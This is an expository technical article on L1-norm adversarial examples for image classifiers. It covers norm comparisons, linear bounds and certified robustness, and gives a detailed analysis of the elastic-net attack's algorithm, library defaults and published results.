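# The L1 Distance in Adversarial Attacks and Robustness Guarantees for Image Classifiers

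## The L1 distance and the two questions asked with it

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They changed photographs so slightly that the difference was hard to see, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, then labelled several of them as ostriches.

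The L1 distance is one of several measures of how much an image has been changed. It adds up the absolute changes to all the pixel values. Researchers use it to ask how small a change can fool a given classifier, and below what size no change can. Attacks answer the first question by producing altered images, and certificates answer the second by proof. For large networks, the smallest change that attacks find is usually larger than the size below which certificates prove that no change can fool the classifier.

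### Images, scores and attackers

A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels, so d = 784. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. Files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, called a grey level. Dividing by 255 puts the values on a scale from 0 to 1, and all distances below use that scale.

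Let x be the original image and δ the perturbation, which is added to x value by value to give the altered image x + δ. No pixel can be darker than black or brighter than white, so every value of x + δ must stay between 0 and 1. This requirement is called the box constraint.

The network gives each class a score, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest one. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The network is right when the margin is positive, so an attack has to push the margin to zero or below. Szegedy and colleagues defined the attacker's task as finding the shortest δ that obeys the box constraint and makes the network choose some class l. The minimum adversarial distortion is the smallest distance at which some altered image changes the decision. Computing it exactly is hard in general, and their attack only approximated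 it.

A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong class. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, so its smallest perturbation is the smallest one across all the targeted attacks, and published distances for the two kinds are not directly comparable. For this reason, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, reported targeted results for the easiest wrong class, a random one and the hardest. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that produce the wanted misclassification.

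Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how each pixel value affects the scores. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the outputs. An attacker who lacks the parameters can instead attack a substitute network and try the result on the real one, which is called a transfer attack. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented at a 2013 conference, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) trained substitutes for detectors of malicious PDF files on only 100 samples each. Their attacks evaded the real detectors almost as often as attacks with full knowledge did. These differences don't affect a certificate, because its proof covers every δ of the stated size, however an attacker might find it.

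The threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make, for example all δ that satisfy the box constraint and have L1 distance at most ε, where ε is called the budget. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) divides attacks into fixed-budget attacks, which try to cause as many errors as possible within a given ε, and minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest δ that causes an error. A successful fixed-budget attack shows only that the minimum is no larger than ε, while a minimum-norm attack estimates the minimum. The two goals can lead to different δ. An image that barely crosses one network's boundary may not cross another's, so *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) uses attacks that use the whole budget to make the classifier as confidently wrong as possible.

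### Four distances

Robustness to "small changes" has no meaning until someone fixes the distance and the budget; the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes both part of the definition of an adversarial example. Four distances dominate the literature:

- L0 counts the values that changed.
- L1 adds up the absolute changes, ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_d|.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
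- L∞ is the largest single change.

Each distance favours a different kind of change, as Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) describe in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. Minimising L0 gives a few changes of any magnitude. L1 also favours localised changes but penalises their size, L2 favours small changes that are less localised, and L∞ favours an even spread over the whole image. In practice, L1 attacks tend to leave scattered, strongly altered pixels that look like salt-and-pepper noise.

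For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once under L0 if any of its three colour values has changed. The L1 distance always sums the absolute changes over all d values, so turning one black pixel white adds 3 to the distance on a colour image and 1 on a greyscale one.

L1 often stands in for L0 because the L1 ball, the set of all δ with ‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε, is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The perturbations that change at most one value do not form a convex set, because the midpoint between a change to the first pixel and a change to the second is a change to both. L0 also jumps from 0 to 1 however small the change to a value is, so its gradient gives an optimiser no direction to follow. The corners of the L1 ball are the points where the whole change is in a single value. In two dimensions, the L1 ball is a diamond, the L2 ball is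 a circle and the L∞ ball is a square.

*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes the smallest convex set that contains every image reachable by changing at most t pixels. For a greyscale image whose pixels are all in the middle of their range, this set is the intersection of an L1 ball with the box of valid pixel values. For any other image, each pixel's change must first be divided by the largest change possible in that direction, which makes the ball lopsided. The box is necessary because it limits how much a linear function can change over the set. With the box, the maximum change is the sum of the function's t largest pixel contributions. Without it, the maximum is t times the single largest contribution, which can be much more, even though the two sets have nearly the same volume in high dimensions.

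Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), who introduced the elastic-net attack in *EAD*, call the L1 norm of δ the "total variation" of the perturbation, and later papers on attacks sometimes repeat the phrase. In image processing, however, total variation means the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. If an attacker brightens every value of a CIFAR-10 image by one grey level, the perturbation has an L1 distance of about 12 but a total variation, in the image-processing sense, of zero.

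### What a budget of 12 allows

The common L1 budget on CIFAR-10 is 12. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses it alongside the standard budgets of 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞. Within this L1 budget, an attacker can change twelve values in an image from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, or change all 3,072 values by 12/3,072 each, which is almost exactly one grey level (1/255).

Changing twelve values by 1 each is possible only if all twelve are already at an end of their range. A value of 0.5 can move by only 0.5 in either direction. If an image's values are drawn evenly between 0 and 1, a value can move by 0.5 on average in a given direction, so a total change of 12 requires changing roughly 24 values. Croce and Hein calculated that the expected number of values changed by the best attack on a linear function is somewhat more than twice the budget.

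An L1 budget therefore limits the total change an attacker can make, but not how that change is spread across the image. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much L1 attacks depend on large changes to a few values. They capped the change to any single value while keeping the L1 budget fixed, at 4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. They ran three attacks on undefended networks, in 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset. In every combination, some cap of 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success, and the median was 97%. On these networks, the salt-and-pepper look seems to come more from how the algorithms work than from any need for concentrated changes. Results were less uniform on networks trained on attacked images.

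### How the distances compare

For any perturbation of d values,

L∞ ≤ L2 ≤ L1 ≤ √d · L2 ≤ d · L∞.

The L1, L2 and L∞ distances are equal when only one value changes. When all values change by the same amount, the last two inequalities become equalities. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation with an L1 distance of 12 that changes twelve values by their full range has an L2 distance of 3.46 and an L∞ distance of 1. Spreading the same L1 distance evenly over all values gives an L2 distance of 0.22 and an L∞ distance of 0.004.

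A guarantee for one distance implies a guarantee for another through this chain. Suppose a proof shows that no δ with L2 distance up to r changes the prediction. Every δ with L1 distance up to r also has L2 distance up to r, so the L2 certificate is also an L1 certificate of the same radius. The resulting L1 certificate is often weak. For example, a guarantee at the standard L2 radius of 0.5 gives an L1 radius of 0.5, which is 1/24 of the usual L1 budget of 12. Converting an L1 certificate to an L2 certificate divides the radius by √d, which is about 55 on CIFAR-10, so an L1 radius of 12 gives an L2 radius of only 0.22. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the same inequalities to extend a theory about L2 attacks to L1 and L∞ attacks, with budgets that change by a factor of up to √d.

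At the standard budgets, none of the three balls contains another, so robustness under one distance does not guarantee robustness under the others. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) works out what guarantees for L1 and L∞ together imply for the distances in between. If the prediction is constant on an L1 ball and on an L∞ ball, it is constant on their union, and for a general network nothing more follows. For a linear classifier, it is also constant on the convex hull of the two balls, because a flat boundary that misses both balls also misses their hull. With an L1 radius of 12 and an L∞ radius of 8/255, the largest L2 ball inside the union has a radius of about 0.22, while the largest inside the hull has a radius of roughly 0.6, above the standard 0.5. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models* (2021) takes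 this as a reason to train networks on L1 and L∞ attacks alone, arguing that ReLU networks plausibly behave similarly because they are piecewise linear.

### The linear case

Linear classifiers are the only family for which a formula gives the minimum adversarial distortion, and they are more relevant to deep networks than their simplicity suggests. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that people had seen adversarial examples as a flaw of deep networks, although linear classifiers have them too. Szegedy and colleagues needed similar distortions to drive both kinds of model to zero accuracy on MNIST, averaging 0.062 per pixel (as a root mean square) for a lightly regularised linear classifier and 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers.

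For two classes, suppose the margin is m = w · x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel value. A perturbation δ changes the margin by w · δ. Each unit of change to value i moves the margin by |wᵢ|, so an attacker with an L1 budget ε lowers the margin most by changing only the value with the largest |wᵢ|, and the margin falls by ε · max |wᵢ|. Under an L∞ budget ε, the attacker can change every value by ε at once, and the margin falls by ε times the sum of all |wᵢ|.

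These are instances of Hölder's inequality, |w · δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The norm ‖·‖_q is the dual of ‖·‖_p: it gives the most a linear function can change over a unit ball. The dual of L1 is L∞, the dual of L∞ is L1, and L2 is its own dual. To reach the boundary the attacker has to remove the whole margin, and the inequality says that this takes a distance of at least m / ‖w‖_q. Some δ always achieves equality, so

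distance to the boundary = margin / dual norm of the weights.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, prove the same formula geometrically, by growing a ball around x until it touches the boundary. The L1 ball touches the boundary at a corner, so changing one value is enough. With more than two classes, the distance to the boundary is the smallest of the distances computed for each wrong class.

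Suppose an image has four pixels, the weights are w = (3, −1, 0.5, 0) and the margin is 1.2. Ignoring the box for now, the L1 distance is the margin divided by the largest weight, 1.2/3 = 0.4, and the attacker covers it by darkening only the first pixel. For L2, the divisor is √(9 + 1 + 0.25) ≈ 3.20 and the distance is 0.375. For L∞, the divisor is 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 and the distance is 0.267. The attacker then lowers the first and third pixels and raises the second, each by 0.267.

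Now let the image be x = (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.5). The first pixel can fall by only 0.1 before it is black, which removes 0.3 of the margin and leaves 0.9. The next-largest weight in absolute value is −1, so the second pixel has to rise by 0.9, and the L1 distance becomes 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.0.

| Distance | Dual norm of w | To the boundary, no box | To the boundary, with the box | Perturbation with the box |
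|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | (−0.1, +0.9, 0, 0) |
| L2 | 3.20 | 0.375 | 0.81 | (−0.1, +0.72, −0.36, 0) |
| L∞ | 4.5 | 0.267 | 0.6 | (−0.1, +0.6, −0.6, 0) |

All three distances grow. L1 grows by the largest factor because its smallest attack puts the whole change on one pixel, and that pixel reaches the end of its range. Biggio and colleagues saw the effect on real data. Their PDF detectors counted keywords, with each count capped at 100, and the L1 distance was the number of keywords an attacker added. Against a linear detector, the attack added the keyword with the largest weight until its count reached the cap, then moved to the next. Between 5 and 10 additions were almost always enough. Attacks on images face the same limit at every step, and an L1 attack that handles the box only approximately misses some of the changes its budget allows.

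For a linear classifier, distances to the boundary under two different norms differ only by a fixed factor, the ratio of two norms of w, so an image that is further from the boundary than another in L2 is also further in L1. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) shows that this fails when the boundary bends, using a set of points that all lie at L2 distance 1 from a boundary but at various L1 and L∞ distances. Changing the norm can therefore change the ranking of images or of classifiers.

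### Upper and lower bounds

No formula gives the minimum adversarial distortion for a deep network, so researchers bound it from above and below. If an attack finds a misclassified image at L1 distance a, the minimum is at most a. A certificate of radius c is a proof that no change up to c alters the prediction, which means the minimum is at least c. Carlini and Wagner describe evaluating robustness as a choice between these two approaches, and remark that proofs are much harder, while a weak attack may give an upper bound too loose to be useful.

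How far an attack's result lies above the minimum depends on the search, and random noise is a very poor search. For a linear classifier with randomly chosen weights, Franceschi and colleagues show that noise drawn from an L1 ball has to be larger than the best perturbation by a factor that grows like √(2d ln d), apart from constants that depend on how often the noise must succeed. At d = 3,072 this is about 220. Even a gradient-based attack can stall, so a failed attack proves nothing about the minimum. Biggio and colleagues initially found neural networks much harder to evade than other detectors, and traced this to flat regions where the gradient is close to zero and the attack stops after a few steps. Adding a term that drew the search towards typical harmless files allowed the attack to continue. Defences can also stall attacks through gradient masking, which makes gradients useless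 to attackers without removing the adversarial examples. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded on every image.

Certifying an image at budget ε requires proving that the margin stays positive over the entire ball. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, call a method complete if "not verified" always means that an adversarial example exists. Complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete. Approximation is also hard in the worst case, since no polynomial-time method can guarantee even a constant fraction of the true radius unless P = NP. Practical methods for larger networks therefore compute only a lower bound on the smallest margin. If the bound is positive, the image is safe, but if it is negative, either the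 image is vulnerable or the bound is too loose. Some methods' guarantees also hold only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%.

Studies usually report these results over a whole test set. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a given attack within budget ε. It is an upper bound on true robustness, since a better attack could lower it. The certified radius of an image is a distance within which the prediction provably cannot change. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. The true share of robust images lies between robust accuracy and certified accuracy. If robust accuracy is 60% and certified accuracy is 40%, then 20% of the images are undecided, because the attack found no adversarial example for them but the proof did not rule one out.

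Part of that gap can arise because many certificates cover the full L1 ball, including points with values below 0 or above 1, which are not images. In the four-pixel example, the best possible certificate of this kind has a radius of 0.4, while no attack that produces a valid image can succeed below 1.0. Only a proof that takes the pixel range into account can close this difference.

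## How the elastic-net attack works

The elastic-net attack looks for a misclassified image as close as possible to the original, so each success gives an upper bound on the minimum adversarial distortion. Chen and colleagues adapted it from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, keeping the loss function, adding an L1 penalty on the perturbation, and replacing the optimiser with one that can handle the penalty.

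### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Let x₀ be the original image, x the altered one and t the target class, so that δ = x − x₀. Carlini and Wagner wanted the closest x in L2 distance that the network assigns to class t. A gradient method can't work with that requirement directly, because an image either meets it or doesn't, and nothing in between tells the optimiser which way to go. They replaced it with a loss that measures how far the target class is from winning:

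f(x, t) = max{ Z_other(x) − Z_t(x), −κ }

Here Z_t is the logit of the target class and Z_other is the highest logit of any other class. Suppose the target's logit is 2 and the highest other logit is 7. The loss is then 5, and its gradient shows how changing each pixel would widen or narrow the gap. Once the target's logit is the highest, the loss is negative, and it keeps falling until that logit exceeds the next highest by κ. After that, the loss stays at −κ and its gradient is zero.

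When the confidence parameter κ is 0, the loss stops falling as soon as the image reaches the boundary of the target class. A larger κ pushes the image further into the target class region, which increases its distance from the original image but makes it more likely to fool a second network in a transfer attack. For an untargeted attack, the margin of the correct class replaces the difference between the two logits, and the rest of the loss is the same.

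Carlini and Wagner then minimise c·f(x, t) + ‖x − x₀‖₂² over all images that obey the box constraint. The weight c sets the trade-off between progress towards the target and distance from the original image. If c is too small, the distance term dominates and the image stays in its original class. The attack succeeds when c is too large, but it tends to move the image further than necessary because the distance term has little effect.

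The right c differs from image to image, so the attack finds it by binary search. *ead.py* (Araujo, 2019), an implementation of the elastic-net attack for the AdverTorch library, starts at c = 0.001 and multiplies c by ten after each failure until one value succeeds. From then on, it tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that succeeded. For example, if 0.1 fails and 1 succeeds, it tries 0.55 next. The attack restarts from the original image for each new c.

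The box constraint requires each pixel to stay between 0 and 1, but an ordinary gradient step can push it outside that range. Carlini and Wagner avoided this with a change of variable, x = (1 + tanh w)/2. Because tanh takes values between −1 and 1, x stays between 0 and 1 for any w the optimiser tries. They used Adam, a common gradient method that adapts the step size for each variable. The change of variable makes x change more slowly near the ends of its range, because the derivative of x with respect to w is 2x(1 − x), which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but about 0.02 for a pixel at 0.01.

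### Adding the L1 penalty

Zou and Hastie introduced the elastic net in 2005 as a regression method. When a regression has thousands of features, statisticians usually want most of the weights to be zero. The lasso achieves this by penalising the sum of the absolute weights, but it tends to keep only one feature from each group of highly correlated features. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks all the weights but rarely makes any of them zero. The elastic net adds the two penalties together and can select a whole group of correlated features.

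Chen and colleagues apply the same pair of penalties to the perturbation. Their attack solves

minimise c·f(x, t) + β‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂², with every pixel of x between 0 and 1.

The loss f is the one above, and β sets the strength of the L1 penalty. When β = 0, the problem is the same as Carlini and Wagner's.

Both penalties pull a changed pixel back towards its original value. The squared L2 term pulls with force 2|δᵢ|, which fades as the pixel approaches that value. The L1 term pulls with force β however small the change is, so a pixel that contributes little to the attack ends up unchanged. The two forces are equal at |δᵢ| = β/2, and the L2 term pulls harder on pixels that have changed by more. For β = 0.001, this threshold is 0.0005, about an eighth of a grey level.

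The four-pixel linear classifier from the previous section, with weights (3, −1, 0.5, 0) and a margin of 1.2, shows the effect. For each of several L1 weights, the table lists the perturbation that reaches the boundary with the lowest total penalty when there is no box constraint.

| L1 weight | Perturbation | L1 distance | L2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.351, +0.117, −0.059, 0) | 0.527 | 0.375 |
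| 0.001 | (−0.351, +0.117, −0.058, 0) | 0.526 | 0.375 |
| 0.01 | (−0.353, +0.114, −0.055, 0) | 0.522 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | (−0.367, +0.089, −0.020, 0) | 0.476 | 0.378 |
| 1 | (−0.400, 0, 0, 0) | 0.400 | 0.400 |

At an L1 penalty weight of 1, the solution is the same as the pure L1 attack's and changes only the first pixel. At 0.01 or below, it is almost the same as with no L1 penalty.

### Shrink, reset or clip

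The L1 penalty has a corner at δᵢ = 0, where its slope jumps from −β to β, so gradient steps can keep overshooting zero. With an L1 weight of β = 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, the penalty moves a pixel by 0.001 per step. A pixel 0.0004 above its original value moves to 0.0006 below it, then back, and never settles at the original value.

Chen and colleagues therefore use the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), which splits the objective in two. The first part, g(x) = c·f(x, t) + ‖x − x₀‖₂², contains the network and the squared L2 distance. ISTA takes an ordinary gradient step on it, with step size α, and arrives at u = x − α∇g(x). The second part contains the L1 penalty and the box. ISTA handles this part with a proximal step, which finds the point that best balances closeness to u against the penalty. No gradient is necessary, because the answer has a formula. In the published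 attack, each pixel follows one of three rules:

- If uᵢ is more than β above the original value, subtract β, and lower the result to 1 if it is still above 1.
- If uᵢ is more than β below the original value, add β, and raise the result to 0 if it is still below 0.
- Otherwise, set the pixel back to its original value.

This is soft-thresholding towards the original image, followed by a clip. The table shows one step with β = 0.001 for three pixels.

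| Original | After the gradient step | Change | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2000 | 0.2008 | +0.0008 | reset | 0.2000 |
| 0.5000 | 0.5100 | +0.0100 | shrink | 0.5090 |
| 0.9995 | 1.0040 | +0.0045 | shrink to 1.0030, then clip | 1.0000 |

Clipping at the end of the proximal step gives the exact minimizer under the box constraint. The step solves a separate one-dimensional convex problem for each pixel, and if the unrestricted minimizer lies outside the allowed interval, the best allowed point is the nearest endpoint. The proximal step therefore doesn't need the tanh transformation.

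### Momentum, settings and the choice of the final image

The version that Chen and colleagues ran is FISTA, a faster form of ISTA that adds momentum. It keeps a second image y, which runs ahead of x in the direction of the last move:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = S_β( y⁽ᵏ⁾ − α_k ∇g(y⁽ᵏ⁾) )

y⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ + k/(k + 3) · ( x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁾ )

S_β stands for the shrink, reset and clip rule. The momentum factor k/(k + 3) starts at 0, reaches 0.5 at k = 3 and 0.9 at k = 27. The attack doesn't clip y, so y can leave the pixel range, but x is a valid image after every step. The attack computes gradients at y and checks x for success, so each iteration takes two passes through the network. CleverHans, a library of attacks, lets users switch to plain ISTA, and its documentation notes that FISTA converges better but needs an extra query per iteration.

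Chen and colleagues used nine binary-search steps for c, starting from 0.001, with 1,000 iterations in each. The step size α starts at 0.01 and decays over the iterations. Attacking one image towards one target class therefore takes 9,000 gradient computations. For users who need speed, the instructions in IBM's *EAD Attack*, the paper's code repository, suggest fixing c at a large value and running a single search step.

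A run usually passes through many successful images. Once the target class leads by κ, the gradient of f vanishes and only the penalties act, so they pull the image back towards the original until the loss becomes active again. The attack has to choose among all the successes, and Chen and colleagues define two decision rules for this:

- The elastic-net (EN) rule keeps the successful image with the smallest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂².
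- The L1 rule keeps the successful image with the smallest ‖δ‖₁.

On MNIST with β = 0.001 and random target classes, the EN rule gave an average L1 distance of 17.40 and the L1 rule gave 14.11. The L1 rule's images had a larger average L2 distance (2.21 against 2.00) and a larger L∞ distance (0.77 against 0.59). At this β, the EN rule selects almost entirely by L2 distance. For a typical image, β‖δ‖₁ is about 0.017 and ‖δ‖₂² is about 4, so the L1 term is less than half a percent of the total. The L1 rule is therefore the better choice for a tight L1 bound, although EN is the default in most libraries.

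### The threshold and the step size

The published rule differs from standard ISTA in one detail, and this detail changes the meaning of β. A standard ISTA step approximates g near the current image by its tangent plane plus ‖z − x‖₂²/(2α), a term that discourages long moves. It then minimises this approximation plus the L1 penalty over all valid images z. Multiplying through by α and completing the square leaves

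½‖z − u‖₂² + αβ‖z − x₀‖₁, with u = x − α∇g(x).

The L1 weight in this problem is αβ, so a standard step moves each pixel back towards its original value by αβ and resets pixels that have changed by no more than αβ. In Chen and colleagues' algorithm, the threshold is β, without the factor α. The elastic-net routine in rlaopt, a general optimisation library, does multiply the elastic net's L1 weight by the step size α to get the threshold.

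With α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the standard threshold is 0.00001. With it, the three pixels in the worked step would come out as 0.20079, 0.50999 and 1, so the first pixel would keep nearly all of its change instead of losing it. Without momentum, the standard rule could pull a pixel back by less than two grey levels over a run of 1,000 iterations. The published rule can pull it back by up to 0.001 per iteration, or the full range from black to white over the run.

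In ISTA, a threshold of β is correct for an L1 weight of β/α, where α is the step size. The published algorithm therefore behaves as though the objective were c·f(x, t) + (β/α)‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂². With β = 0.001, the effective L1 weight starts at 0.1, a hundred times the weight in the stated objective. It grows as the step size shrinks, so the objective changes throughout the run and gives L1 increasing priority. In Araujo's code, the step size at iteration k of N is 0.01·√(1 − k/N). With 1,000 iterations, the effective weight is 0.14 halfway through, 0.2 at three quarters, and about 3.2 at the last iteration.

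Araujo's code follows the paper here. It takes the gradient of only the logit loss and the squared L2 term, then compares each pixel's change with β itself. The torchattacks library does the same, but its code shares comments with Araujo's, including a misspelling of "polynomial", so their agreement is weak evidence that anyone checked the rule independently. The CleverHans and Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation describes β as a trade-off between L1 and L2, while the Foolbox documentation describes its equivalent as controlling L1 regularisation. None of the three mentions a link to the step size.

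The next table gives the default settings of these libraries and the L1 weight that the published threshold implies at the first iteration. All the libraries start with a step size of 0.01.

| Implementation | β | Iterations per search step | Implied initial L1 weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| CleverHans | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 |
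| torchattacks | 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Araujo (AdverTorch) | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Foolbox | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 |

Even with the missing factor, the distances that the attack finds are still upper bounds on the minimum. But the omission affects tuning, because dividing the step size by ten, normally a harmless way to search more carefully, also makes the L1 penalty ten times stronger.

This threshold also affects the binary search. At the original image the distance terms have no gradient, so a pixel starts to move only if c times the slope of f in that pixel exceeds β/α. With c = 0.001, β = 0.001 and α = 0.01, the slope must exceed 100, compared with 1 under a standard threshold. If no pixel has a slope that steep, the image stays unchanged for all 1,000 iterations, because the condition only becomes stricter as α shrinks. The early search steps may then only raise c.

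Large values of β can increase the L1 distance. On CIFAR-10 with the L1 rule, the average L1 distance fell to 5.15 at β = 0.005 but rose to 6.57 at β = 0.05. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to excessive shrinking and thresholding. At β = 0.05, a pixel at its original value has to move by more than 0.05, about 13 grey levels, in a single gradient step, or thresholding resets it.

### What the proof of optimality covers

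The "proof of optimality" in the paper's supplement correctly shows that the shrink, reset and clip rule gives the exact minimum of ½‖z − u‖₂² + β‖z − x₀‖₁ over all valid images z. This problem is convex and doesn't involve the network. The supplement then inserts the rule into the proximal gradient algorithm but omits the step size α. The standard algorithm requires the proximal step for α times the penalty.

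Restoring the factor would still not prove that the attack finds the closest adversarial example, because the proof covers only the arithmetic within a single step. The convergence guarantees for ISTA and FISTA assume that g is convex and that its gradient changes gradually. Under these assumptions and with a small enough step size, the objective approaches its minimum at a rate of 1/k for ISTA and 1/k² for FISTA. Chen and colleagues cite the second rate, which is the best possible for methods that use only gradients, as a reason to choose FISTA. But g contains a deep network, which is not convex, so the search can settle in a local minimum and miss a closer adversarial example.

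### Testing the change of variable

Chen and colleagues could have kept the tanh transformation and added the L1 penalty to the objective. To show why they didn't, they ran this version with Adam and compared it with their own algorithm under the EN rule, using 1,000 correctly classified test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Both succeeded on nearly every image. The table gives the average L1 distances for random target classes.

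| β | MNIST, proximal | MNIST, tanh | CIFAR-10, proximal | CIFAR-10, tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.63 | 22.46 | 13.39 | 13.62 |
| 0.00001 | 22.60 | 22.66 | 12.24 | 13.43 |
| 0.0001 | 20.98 | 23.11 | 10.40 | 13.64 |
| 0.001 | 17.40 | 22.42 | 8.18 | 13.35 |
| 0.01 | 13.56 | 22.27 | 8.11 | 11.51 |

Raising β from 0 to 0.01 cut the proximal method's L1 distance on MNIST by 40% but increased its L2 distance from 1.95 to 2.40. The tanh version's L1 distance fell by less than 1%. Chen and colleagues saw similarly little change with three other optimisers. They attribute this to ordinary gradient methods working poorly on functions with corners, and they point out that the tanh version can't use ISTA either, because its L1 penalty has a tanh inside it.

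The threshold is another possible explanation, which the comparison doesn't rule out. The tanh version minimises the objective as stated, with an L1 weight of β, while the proximal method uses β/α, which is at least a hundred times larger. At a weight of 0.01, the L1 penalty has a larger gradient than the L2 penalty only on pixels that have changed by less than 0.005. The largest single change in an MNIST attack averaged about 0.5, so the L1 penalty would probably have had little effect on the perturbation even with a perfect optimiser. In the four-pixel example, the exact solution at a weight of 0.01 had an L1 distance only 1% below that of the solution with no penalty. The failure of four different optimisers to respond also fits this explanation.

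The CIFAR-10 results are also consistent with this. Perturbations are much smaller on CIFAR-10, with the largest change averaging about 0.04, so a weight of 0.01 should have more influence. The tanh version's L1 distance did fall, by 15%.

A fairer comparison matches the two methods by effective weight. The proximal method with β = 0.0001 starts with an effective weight of 0.01, the same as the tanh version with β = 0.01. At these settings, the proximal method's L1 distance is 6% lower on MNIST (20.98 against 22.27) and 10% lower on CIFAR-10 (10.40 against 11.51), but its weight also rises during the run. When both methods use β = 0.01, its distances are 39% and 30% lower. Most of the difference that Chen and colleagues measured therefore probably comes from the stronger penalty rather than the better optimiser. Running the tanh version with L1 weights between 0.1 and 1 would settle this,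 but the largest weight they tried was 0.01.

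## What the elastic-net attack showed and what it left open

In 2017, Chen and colleagues tested the elastic-net attack on classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It found adversarial examples at much smaller L1 distances than earlier attacks had. Over the next year, members of the same group used it to defeat three published defences. The experiments left open how far these distances are from the true minimum, how much of the attack's success came from the L1 penalty, and whether people would notice the changes to the images.

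### Distances on undefended networks

The experiments used 1,000 correctly classified test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet. The ImageNet classifier was Inception-v3, which takes colour images of 299 × 299 pixels, or 268,203 values. All the attacks were targeted. The table gives average distances for random target classes, with β = 0.001 and κ = 0. Both attacks succeeded on every image at these settings.

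The last column shows how concentrated the perturbations were. It uses a measure from Shirian and colleagues, the squared L1 distance divided by the squared L2 distance. If k values change by equal amounts and the rest stay the same, this ratio is k. The figures are approximate because they come from average distances.

| Dataset | Attack | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Effective number of changed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
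| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 22.46 | 1.97 | 0.51 | 130 |
| MNIST | Elastic-net, EN rule | 17.40 | 2.00 | 0.59 | 76 |
| MNIST | Elastic-net, L1 rule | 14.11 | 2.21 | 0.77 | 41 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner | 13.62 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 1,210 |
| CIFAR-10 | Elastic-net, EN rule | 8.18 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 270 |
| CIFAR-10 | Elastic-net, L1 rule | 6.07 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 98 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner | 232.2 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 108,000 |
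| ImageNet | Elastic-net, EN rule | 69.47 | 1.56 | 0.24 | 2,000 |
| ImageNet | Elastic-net, L1 rule | 40.9 | 1.60 | 0.29 | 660 |

Compared with the Carlini–Wagner attack, the L1 rule cut the L1 distance by 37% on MNIST, 55% on CIFAR-10 and 82% on ImageNet. The reduction can be greater on larger images because the L1 distance can be up to √d times the L2 distance, and √d is 28 on MNIST and 518 on these ImageNet images. An L2 attack can make small changes across the whole image while adding little to the L2 distance. On ImageNet, the Carlini–Wagner attack changed each value by less than a quarter of a grey level on average.

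In exchange, the other distances grew. On ImageNet, the L2 distance more than doubled and the largest single change rose from about 8 grey levels to 75. The capped attacks of Shirian and colleagues suggest that an L1 attack can avoid much of this increase when its budget is larger than it needs. For one of these attacks on ImageNet, the median L∞ distance was 0.016 with the cap and 0.46 without it, at the same L1 distance. Their comparison used perturbations within a fixed budget, so it doesn't show that the smallest L1 perturbations can also be spread out.

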